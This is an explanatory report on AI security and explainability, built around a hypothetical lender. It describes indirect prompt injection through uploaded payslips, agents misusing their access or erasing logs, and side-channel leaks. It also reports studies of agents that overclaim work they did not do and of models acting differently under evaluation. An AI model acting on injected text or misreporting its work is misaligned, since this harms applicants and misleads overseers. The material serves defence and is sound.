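# Securing AI systems and the people who use them while keeping decisions explainable

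## The parts of an AI system and the people who depend on it

A deployed AI system is a machine-learning model in use, together with the instructions, data stores, tools, memory, logs and user interface around it. Organisations use such systems to score loan applications, sort job candidates and answer customers. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it. It has two duties that sometimes conflict. It must keep the system secure, so that nobody can steal from it, corrupt it or use it to harm its users. It must also keep the system explainable, so that it can tell customers, regulators and its own engineers truthfully why the system produced a particular output.

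### Predictive models, chat assistants and agents

A predictive model takes a fixed set of facts and returns a number or a label. *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of credit underwriting, where a model uses data on past loans to estimate how likely a new applicant is to default. A chat assistant runs on a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A person reads the text and decides what to do with it. In an agent, the language model also chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database or an email account, with little human supervision. A chat assistant becomes an agent once its operator connects it to tools that can change something.

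Attackers can reach more through an agent than through a predictive model. A loan applicant can give a predictive model only the values on the form, whereas an agent reads open-ended text from strangers and can act on it. Six security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that every tool, data source and memory store in an agent gives attackers another way in.

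Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" for the same technology. This is why a set of draft security guidelines from NIST is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026).

### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender receives 50,000 loan applications a year, and a predictive model scores each one for default risk. The lender also runs an assistant that handles 1,000,000 messages a year. Applicants see only a chat window, but the assistant is an agent because it reads the documents they upload, updates their records and sends email.

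That comes to about 137 applications and 2,740 messages a day. A fault that affects one message in 10,000 would turn up 100 times a year. The two systems are also linked through the applicant's record, where the assistant writes figures that the scoring model later reads.

### One request from end to end

Suppose an applicant signs in, uploads a new payslip and asks the assistant to correct the income on file.

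The applicant is the user, the person who interacts with the system directly. An attacker who signs in as the applicant can read the file and perhaps redirect the loan money. The applicant submits the request through the interface, a web page that accepts text and files and displays replies. If the page displays the model's output without checking it, an attacker who can steer that output can show the applicant a false link.

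Software then attaches the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt. NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, uses a prompt for a "helpful financial assistant" as its example. An attacker may want to read the system prompt, which can contain the lender's internal rules, or to override it.

The software also fetches documents relevant to the request, here the payslip and the lender's policy on proof of income. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The instructions, the message and the documents reach the model as text in the same channel, and NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to that design. An attacker can hide a sentence in a payslip that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the lender's. This attack is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in content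 the model reads, such as the payslip.

The language model now produces a reply or a request to use a tool. Some attackers target the model itself. A competitor might build a copy from its answers (model extraction), and another attacker might work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data (membership inference). A third might have altered that data months earlier so that the model misbehaves (data poisoning). For this lender, all three attacks are more likely to target the scoring model, because the lender trained it on its own customers' records.

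The next part is the tools, which the assistant uses to change the income figure and email a confirmation. An attacker who targets them wants to use the assistant's authority. The agencies' guidance describes a scenario in which a purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The entries in the audit log look legitimate because a trusted agent made them.

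The assistant may also write a note to its memory, which it carries from one conversation to the next. A false note planted there can do damage for a long time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body, warns that an agent can go on acting on a corrupted premise "long after the original source is gone".

Finally, the system logs each step. An attacker may want to erase the log to hide their actions. In one scenario from the agencies' guidance, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Other attackers want to read the log, which may hold copies of payslips, messages and internal documents that the lender guards carefully everywhere else.

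### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort these harms into three categories, usually using the definitions in NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004).

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. The lender loses it when the assistant emails one applicant's payslip to another. Integrity means protecting information from improper change or destruction. If hidden text in a payslip makes the assistant record an income of 60,000 instead of 30,000, the scoring model will correctly calculate a score from a false income. Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker can flood the assistant with inputs that use as much computation as possible, so that honest applicants get no answer.

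NIST defines integrity more broadly for machine learning. An attacker who fills in the lender's form in a way that makes the model misjudge the risk has violated integrity, even if the lender's database is unchanged, because the system now produces the output the attacker wanted. NIST also groups model theft and training data leaks under "privacy", where older security documents would use "confidentiality". For generative systems, it adds a fourth attacker aim, misuse, which means getting around the operator's restrictions, for instance to have the lender's assistant draft scam emails.

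### Whose interests are at stake

An affected person is anyone the system makes decisions about or holds data on, whether or not they use it. The applicant is both a user and an affected person. The applicant's spouse, whose salary appears on a joint bank statement, is affected but may never have opened the chat window. A loan officer who looks up scores is a user, but the system makes no decisions about the officer.

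These people's interests can conflict. A declined applicant wants to know exactly why, but the lender would rather hide how its model works from competitors and fraudsters. The spouse may want the bank statement deleted, while an investigator wants it kept. Any applicant could be an attacker, so the lender has to serve people whom its software should not treat as trustworthy.

Control is uneven too. The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, tool providers and users. In the lender's case, the company that trained the language model can make it harder to deceive, and the lender decides which records and tools the assistant can access, but the applicant controls little beyond a password.

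The law gives the applicant some leverage. US creditors who turn down a consumer must state their "principal reasons", according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). India's central bank has a similar rule for rejected loan applications. But a credit model may combine several hundred decision trees. The bank then has no single coefficient to quote in its letter and must explain the rejection another way, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

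### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information about why a system produced an output, beyond the output itself. Five kinds come up repeatedly.

Feature attribution assigns each input a contribution to the model's output. For a loan application, it might show that the size of the loan raised the applicant's risk score a lot and a steady job lowered it a little. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to average how much the score changes when each input is added, over the different orders in which the inputs could be added.

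A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, for example, "We would have approved a loan of 8,000." A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its answer, such as a few lines working out that the policy requires three payslips and the applicant has sent one. A source citation points to the document behind a statement, such as a link in the assistant's reply to the lending policy's paragraph on self-employed income. An action record is written by the software around the model, not the model itself, and lists what the system did, such as opening the payslip at 14:02 and changing the income field at 14:03.

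### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour on a given input. Faithfulness has little to do with how well an explanation reads.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built almost exactly the system that a lender might want. They trained a credit model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications, computed LIME and SHAP attributions, and had a small language model explain the main ones in two or three plain sentences. In the case they audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The written explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, although all three had lowered the risk according to the attributions. It omitted the size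 of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. This is one case with one small model and gives no failure rate, but the text was fluent and would have passed a casual reading.

The attribution methods LIME and SHAP agreed on eight of the ten most important features but ranked features differently. LIME's top feature came eleventh under SHAP. SHAP gave little weight to an applicant's previous default because the internal loan grade already reflected it. A letter that left out the default would describe the model accurately but still mislead the applicant.

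There is also no single agreed test of which explanation is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these tests keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks that the output stays the same. Another deletes those inputs and checks that the output changes. Suppose a model declines anyone with either a past default or a poor grade, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the default passes the first test but fails the second, because the poor grade alone is enough for a refusal.

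Explanations that a language model writes about itself are even less reliable. To test reasoning traces, researchers add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the trace mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), between 39.7% and 89.9% of traces mentioned the hint, depending on the model. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of such tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

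Citations have a similar weakness, because a model can write its answer first and then attach a passage that looks close enough. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguished whether a source supports a statement from whether the model relied on that source, two questions that earlier work had conflated. For up to 57% of the citations they tested, the model had not relied on the source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions drawn from Wikipedia. These are separate experiments, so the lower figure is not evidence of progress.

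For agents, the important comparison is between the closing report and the action record. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and checked their reports against the logged tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not looked at every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. These rates may not carry over to handling loan applicants, which is different work from reviewing files, but the same kind of error also occurs in customer-style tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a booking agent that reported a payment confirmation no tool had returned,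 then created real calendar entries based on it.

To find out whether the assistant sent an email, the lender should check the action record rather than ask the assistant. The record shows what happened but often not why, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agent logs are large, repetitive and hard to extract anything useful from.

### Where security and explainability meet

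Security and explainability sometimes require the same information. An investigator tracing the effects of a doctored payslip needs to know which documents the assistant read, which version of the model was running and which records changed. The lender needs much the same facts to answer an applicant who disputes a refusal. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a design for explanation systems, accordingly treats audit logs and version records as part of explaining a model. Under the security standard in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), an explanation counts only if it connects to evidence that someone can inspect, suits the recipient's role and states its limits. The two goals conflict when an explanation also helps an attacker. A counterfactual that tells an honest applicant how much to borrow also reveals the approval threshold to a fraudster, and enough explanations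 can help a rival train a copy of the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, ties the exposure to the deployment and the recipient rather than to LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals as such. The same attribution may be harmless when shown to an auditor but useful to an attacker who can request thousands of them. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev says that nobody can maximise explainability and resistance to attack at the same time, and that each organisation has to decide its own priorities.

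## Mapping the system and ranking the threats

An operator needs to know which attacks it faces before it can set priorities between security and explainability. The usual method is threat modelling. The operator lists its AI systems, maps how data moves through them, works out what attackers want and can reach, describes plausible attacks, ranks them and assigns each one an owner.

### Listing every system in use

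The list has to include tools that staff adopted without asking. In its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment*, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre tells public bodies to start by identifying their key assets and setting usage policies that also cover AI tools already in informal use.

Suppose the example lender knows about its scoring model and its assistant, then finds two more AI systems by checking card statements, sign-in records and network logs. A loan officer has been pasting bank statements into a public chatbot for summaries, and a supplier's update has switched on an AI search feature in the document archive. Using the chatbot this way leaks applicants' data and also makes decisions harder to explain. If the officer declined someone because of a bad summary, analysing the scoring model would not reveal it.

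For each system, the lender records the supplier, the model version, what data the system can read, what it can change and who can put text or data into it. The officer presumably uses the chatbot because it saves time, so a ban without an approved replacement may just lead the officer to use it on a personal phone.

### Drawing data flows and trust boundaries

The lender then draws each component as a box and each movement of data as an arrow. It marks every trust boundary, where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted component. When an applicant uploads a payslip to correct an income figure, the file crosses one boundary at the upload page and another when its text enters the language model's input. The assistant's request to change the record crosses a third.

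The step from the applicant's record to the scoring model is easy to miss because both are in the lender's network. But the income figure came from a stranger's payslip, and storing it in the lender's database did not make it more reliable.

The diagram should have arrows both to and from each tool because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, a tool can send instructions back to the language model. They also note that some tools work outside the area the operator monitors. The diagram should therefore show where logging stops, since the lender will struggle to explain anything that happened beyond that point.

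### Naming assets, attackers and their access

The lender's assets include the loan money, applicants' documents, the scoring model and the accuracy of its records. The logs are an asset too, because the lender needs them to explain decisions.

Attackers differ mainly in the access they start with. An applicant has a login and can upload files. A competitor can submit hundreds of applications under invented names. A loan officer can already open customer files, and a supplier's software may run inside the network. A stranger can reach only what the lender exposes to the internet.

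A stranger's apparent skill used to help people judge whether to worry about them, but it is now a poor guide. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that AI now lets people carry out complete attacks they couldn't have managed before.

### Who is attacking in late 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs a language model to search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Developers wrote these frameworks for security testers, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent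 framework is Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

These attacks can require very little input from the attacker. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, an old kind of weakness in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs part of it as a command.

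The NCSC says it has not seen attackers exploit any new weaknesses and that standard security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The frameworks are fairly easy to detect because they are noisy, though later ones may be quieter.

Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about breaches in October (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026). Most reported sharp increases, many of them between 30% and 100%. Sophos and Huntress saw no change from the year before. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. Many of these firms sell help with breaches, and they measured against different baselines. The survey is good evidence that breaches rose, but it provides little evidence of how much more likely a serious breach has become for any one lender.

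The main lesson for the lender is that these attackers target the ordinary software around the model, through weaknesses such as a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection. A threat model that covered only prompt injection and model theft would miss these attacks.

### Writing attack scenarios

A scenario describes who the attacker is, what access they start with, what they do at each step and what the operator loses. For example, an applicant uploads a payslip with hidden text, the assistant records a false income, and the scoring model approves a loan that the applicant cannot repay. "Someone compromises the assistant" is too vague to rank. The lender could stop the payslip attack at any step, and should keep a record at each one.

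*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is a good source of threat scenarios for AI agents and sorts the risks into five groups. The Australian Signals Directorate published it on May 1, 2026 with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

Privilege risks arise when an agent can do more than its task requires. In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker gains a purchasing agent's broad access through one minor tool. The organisation granted that access for convenience and reviewed it only at launch. Other agents have come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs, and the attacker's payments set off no alert. Security specialists call the agent a confused deputy, because someone with few rights has tricked it into using its own. The lender's assistant could be tricked in the same way, since it can edit the income field and applicants cannot.

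Design and configuration risks come from how the organisation sets the agent up. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent includes a third-party scheduling component that nobody reviewed thoroughly. The agent reuses stored permission decisions, although sensitive account functions should need a fresh check each time. An attacker who controls the component can therefore use those functions, then move on to the billing and refund agents.

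Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something harmful or unexpected, whether or not an attacker is involved. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One scenario describes a failure that no single bug explains. Several agents keep handing unclear subtasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

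Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action. For example, several agents might each make a small part of the decision to approve a wrong payment, with the evidence scattered across separate logs. Rerunning the request may not reveal the cause, because the agents can act differently the second time. The operator then cannot trace an attack or give an affected person a truthful explanation.

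Because the groups overlap, they work better as prompts for finding scenarios than as categories for counting them. The procurement scenario, for example, involves excessive privileges, an out-of-date permission review and misleading logs.

The agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst starts from an unacceptable loss and asks which actions could lead to it, even if every component works as designed. The method suits the payslip attack, in which the scoring model does what the lender built it to do.

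### Should agents only do low-risk work?

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process. Taken literally, this advice rules out the lender's assistant, which reads payslips and changes figures that affect loan decisions.

The main argument for using agents more widely is that they may help least with low-risk routine work. The consultancy McKinsey, which has a commercial interest in AI adoption, argues in *One year of agentic AI* that agents can add more complexity than value to standardised work such as investor onboarding. It expects larger gains from work that varies from case to case. One of its examples is a financial-services company that reduced the need for human checking by using agents to extract complex financial information, a task similar to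 reading payslips.

The risk an agent poses depends on what it can change and what it can leak, so an agent that handles varied work is not necessarily risky. For example, the payslips of self-employed applicants come in many forms, but an agent that reads them and only suggests an income figure cannot corrupt the record.

Parts of the guidance support this narrower reading. The agencies recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in such work. They also recommend rating each of an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* similarly favours narrow internal workflows in which officials make the final decisions.

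In August 2026 the UK's NCSC, one of the six agencies, published interim advice for organisations whose agents have considerable autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the advice covers agents with access to live systems and tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs.

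The low-risk rule is a sensible place to start, and the agencies say they are cautious because security practices and standards are still immature. But it is too blunt as a permanent rule for whole systems. The lender could let the assistant answer policy questions on its own, have a person confirm each income change, and give the assistant no power to release money. If there were 20,000 income changes a year and each took three minutes to confirm, confirming them would take 1,000 hours, a little over half of one full-time job. The assistant would still read sensitive documents, so this arrangement protects the integrity of the records much better than their confidentiality.

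### What the taxonomies are good for

Public lists of attacks help the lender find scenarios it has missed. They work best after the lender has written its own scenarios, because a team that starts from a public list tends to describe a generic system instead of the one it runs.

NIST's 2025 catalogue, AI 100-2, is the best of them for naming an attack precisely. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. It also gives each attack a reference number, so an auditor and a supplier can be sure they mean the same one. It covers predictive models as well as generative ones, so it is the natural choice for the scoring model.

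MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, arranges techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, from reconnaissance to damage. This helps with building a scenario step by step, and it helps investigators who have found one step work out what probably came before it.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security non-profit, publishes lists of ten major risks. One covers language-model applications and another, for 2026, covers agentic ones. The lists suit design meetings with developers who are not security specialists. Their order reflects applications in general, so the lender should not use it to rank its own threats.

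The six agencies caution that ATLAS and OWASP's language-model list focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks that affect only agents, so the lender should also check its assistant against OWASP's agentic list.

### NIST's unfinished control overlays

Once the lender knows its threats, it has to choose safeguards, which security standards call controls. NIST publishes a large general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and an overlay is a selection from that catalogue adapted to one kind of system. NIST renamed its AI overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, but did not change the documents it had already issued.

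By that date, only the overlay for predictive AI had reached an annotated outline, dated January 2026, and none had gone further. NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, April to June 2026. The project page, last updated in October, lists no such draft. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, with the overlay on agents coming last.

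The outline's method is already usable. NIST matches each attack in AI 100-2 to controls in SP 800-53, notes which of those controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the selection to the use case. One of its two worked cases is software that screens job applicants' CVs. This resembles loan scoring because strangers supply the input and the operator uses later outcomes to update the model. NIST assumes a moderate-impact system whose operator already has the standard controls for that level, so a lender without them would have to put them in place first.

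### Ranking the lender's threats

A simple way to rank threats is to multiply the number of times each one is likely to succeed in a year by the loss it causes each time. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Threat | Successes per year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss | Can the lender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a payslip leads to a bad loan | 12 | $10,000 | $120,000 | Partly |
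| A thief takes over an applicant's account and redirects the loan | 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | Partly |
| An intruder copies the assistant's logs | 0.02 | $4,000,000 | $80,000 | No |
| A flood of requests stops the assistant | 5 | $8,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| A competitor copies the scoring model | 0.1 | $300,000 | $30,000 | No |

A figure of 0.02 means one successful attack every 50 years on average. Suppose AI-assisted attacks have made the log theft more likely and nothing else in the table has changed. If its likelihood rises by 30%, the expected loss becomes $104,000 and the threat moves from third place to second. If its likelihood doubles, the expected loss becomes $160,000 and the threat moves to first.

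Those two increases are the ends of the range that many firms gave Reuters. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed flat, which would be a reason to keep the estimate unchanged. The lender's top priority therefore depends on whether the current rise includes serious breaches or mostly minor ones, which the survey does not show.

The original estimate is also very uncertain. If the true likelihood could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.1, the expected loss is between $20,000 and $400,000, and the threat could rank anywhere from last to first. The calculation is still useful because it shows the lender which assumption to investigate.

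### Why reversibility needs its own column

Account takeover and log theft have similar expected losses, $90,000 and $80,000, but they need different defences. Takeovers happen almost every month in this example, so the lender can repay the victims, study each case and improve its checks. A log theft may not happen for decades, but nobody can get the copied payslips back afterwards. The lender has to protect the logs beforehand or keep payslips out of them.

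The $4,000,000 also includes only the lender's loss. If criminals obtain applicants' documents, the applicants and any spouses named in them may suffer for years.

Some risk scores build reversibility into the total, for example by doubling the score of anything permanent. A reader then cannot tell whether a threat ranks high because it is frequent or because it is irreversible. A separate column for reversibility makes this clear and can help the reader find a cheap fix. If the lender held every payout for 24 hours after a change of bank account, it could cancel many fraudulent payouts before the money left.

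### Giving each threat an owner

Each threat needs a named person with the authority and budget to act on it. DIGIT reports that the UK's NCSC says a human must be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives. The NCSC also says an agent is not ready to be deployed if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

Someone on the team that sees the resulting losses should own each threat. The lender's head of fraud might own the payslip threat even though engineers run the assistant, because the fraud team sees the bad loans. The owner records whether the lender will reduce the risk, accept it or stop the activity, and which assumption, if wrong, would change that decision. For the log theft, that assumption is the rate of serious breaches.

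The owner reviews the entry whenever the system gains a tool, a data source, a new model version or wider permissions.

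## Protecting the people who use the system

Some serious harms to applicants are missing from the lender's threat table. If someone on an applicant's home network works out that the applicant is asking about bankruptcy, the lender loses nothing and may never find out. The lender should still treat this harm as a security failure, add it to the table, and assign someone to manage it. Harm to applicants can come from stored conversations, patterns in encrypted traffic, data that leaks between users, and an assistant that an attacker has turned against them.

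### Stored conversations

On McHire, a recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site in 2025, as they recount in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*. They tried prompt injection on Olivia and failed, apparently because it could give only preset replies. Then they found a login link for Paradox.ai staff, entered "123456" as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant.

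They applied for a job there and noticed that the site fetched their application by its number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the site returned a stranger's application. The software never checked whether they were allowed to see that record, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference. The data included the applicant's name, email address, phone number and home address, along with a token that let anyone sign in as the applicant and read the chat. The widely quoted figure of 64 million counts application records, so the number of people may be smaller.

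The researchers reported the flaw on June 30. The staff login stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed a full fix the next evening. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's said the effect was limited because the researchers had viewed only five records. That count excludes anyone else who might have guessed the same password earlier. Paradox.ai called the lapse an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security (2025) questioned that claim because of other recent breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam.

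The closest parallel to the lender's assistant is a customer-service assistant at Sears Home Services, a US appliance repair company. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, the security researcher Fowler (2026) described three databases with no password or encryption. According to SC Media, they held 3.7 million records from 2024 to 2026, including nearly 1.4 million audio recordings and over 54,000 complete chats. As Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes, some recordings ran for hours and captured household noise after the customer had finished the call, even though the company didn't need those recordings to book a repair.

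General-purpose chat apps hold even more sensitive material because people confide in them. A researcher gained access to 300 million messages from over 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). A badly configured database had exposed them. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly and had requested help with suicide notes. Large leaks continued into the autumn, when 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026).

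### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Checking every request for a record would have prevented the McHire flaw. The lender should also assume that some check will eventually fail, and keep less data so that less is exposed. At 1,000,000 messages a year, it would hold 3,000,000 messages if it kept chats for three years, but about 247,000 if it kept them for 90 days. If the $4,000,000 estimate for a log theft assumed three years of messages, and the loss is proportional to their number, keeping only 90 days would cut the loss to about $330,000. The actual saving would be smaller because an investigation costs about the same either way.

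Collecting less data also protects identity checks, because a caller who has read a leaked chat can answer questions about the applicant's address, employer and previous loans.

Deletion doesn't protect messages from an attacker who copies them as they arrive. The security company Dragos demonstrated this by sending nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026, each with its own web link and working access keys to an empty account. Anyone who used a link or key revealed that they had read the prompt. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in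 late October and tested some of the keys within hours.

Many of the stolen prompts carried a "zero data retention" setting. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that, under this setting, the host does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. HD Moore of Dragos said, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, removed three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 access points offered by those three and others. The lender's best protection here is to leave data out of the prompt. The assistant can read an income figure from a payslip without sending the applicant's name, address or account number to the model's host.

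### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can sometimes work out the topic of a conversation with a language model without decrypting it. The model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most services send each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Standard web encryption hides the content but adds a constant number of bytes to each piece, so longer pieces remain longer. The eavesdropper can therefore see the relative sizes of the pieces and the time between them, which depend on what the model is writing.

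McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much this sequence reveals. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone, and kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training for the test.

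They scored the classifiers on a measure that combines the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic with the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged. A perfect score is 100%, and guessing would give about 50%. The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models according to the paper's results table, but on 17 according to its text. The lowest score was 71%, on one of Amazon's models.

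McDonald and Bar Or's most alarming result is a projection that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper looking for one conversation in 10,000 could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They advise caution because they extrapolated from a much smaller test. Even if that test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions, one false alarm would imply about 0.85 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. The eavesdropper would catch only 0.2 target conversations in the same number, so about four in five flags would be wrong. The projection of no false alarms therefore rests on very little data. The risk could also be greater than projected, because the classifiers improved with more training data and the researchers did not test longer conversations, which may reveal more.

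They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while several other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI's and Microsoft's fix adds random text of varying length to each piece of the reply, which reduced the score on one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time and inserting fake packets had similar effects on another model, but the fake packets typically doubled or tripled traffic.

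Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, even with a score of 92.9%. That is reasonable for mass surveillance. For two models that scored 91% and 93% in the main test, before any fixes, about 2% of an eavesdropper's flags were correct when one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic and the eavesdropper settled for finding a tenth of those conversations. But if one conversation in 100 were on the topic, the same error rate would make about 70% of flags correct. Applicants often ask a lender about missed payments, so an employer or partner who controls the Wi-Fi is a more realistic threat to them than a government searching millions of chats.

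Later work suggests that the underlying leak is general. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, with a mean accuracy of 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing. They used small open models in a laboratory and only 60 different prompts, so their result doesn't measure how well the commercial fixes work.

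The lender can avoid most of this leak by sending each reply in one piece. Applicants would wait a few seconds longer before seeing any text, which matters little in a chat about a loan. The total length would still be visible, and it can reveal, for example, the language of the reply.

### Data that crosses between users

An assistant that serves many people can give one person's data to another. The simplest way this can happen is through a cache, which stores earlier results to avoid repeating work. Suppose the lender's assistant caches answers by the wording of the question. One applicant asks, "How much do I still owe?" and the assistant looks up the balance. When a second applicant asks the same question, the cache returns the first applicant's balance. A memory shared by all applicants has the same weakness, as does a document search across everyone's payslips.

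The time a model takes to reply can reveal what other people have sent it. A model's host may save its work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the reply faster. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which an attacker who shares the same server submits guesses and times the replies. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text.

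Another way to speed up a model is to have a simpler program guess the next few tokens, which the model then accepts or rejects together. Correct guesses arrive in larger groups, so someone watching the traffic can tell which guesses were right. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, on Schneier on Security, describes researchers who used this to tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, with over 75% accuracy. When the guesses came from a store of confidential text, they extracted that text at more than 25 tokens a second, a rate at which a 300-token payslip would take about 12 seconds. These were laboratory tests, and the attack on stored text works only if the host draws its guesses from private documents.

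To keep applicants' data apart, the lender's software should take the applicant's identity from the login and restrict every search, cache and memory to that person before the language model receives any data. Instructing the model to keep the data apart is a much weaker protection, because the model would already have other applicants' data and someone could trick it into revealing them. General answers about lending policy can stay in a shared cache.

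Keeping users' information separate is harder for joint applications. Two spouses need to see the same loan, but one may have told the assistant about a plan to leave the other. The lender should give them a shared loan file and separate conversations. The lender can't inspect the servers of the company that hosts its model, so its protection against timing leaks depends on the host's assurance that customers do not share caches.

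### An assistant that misleads its own user

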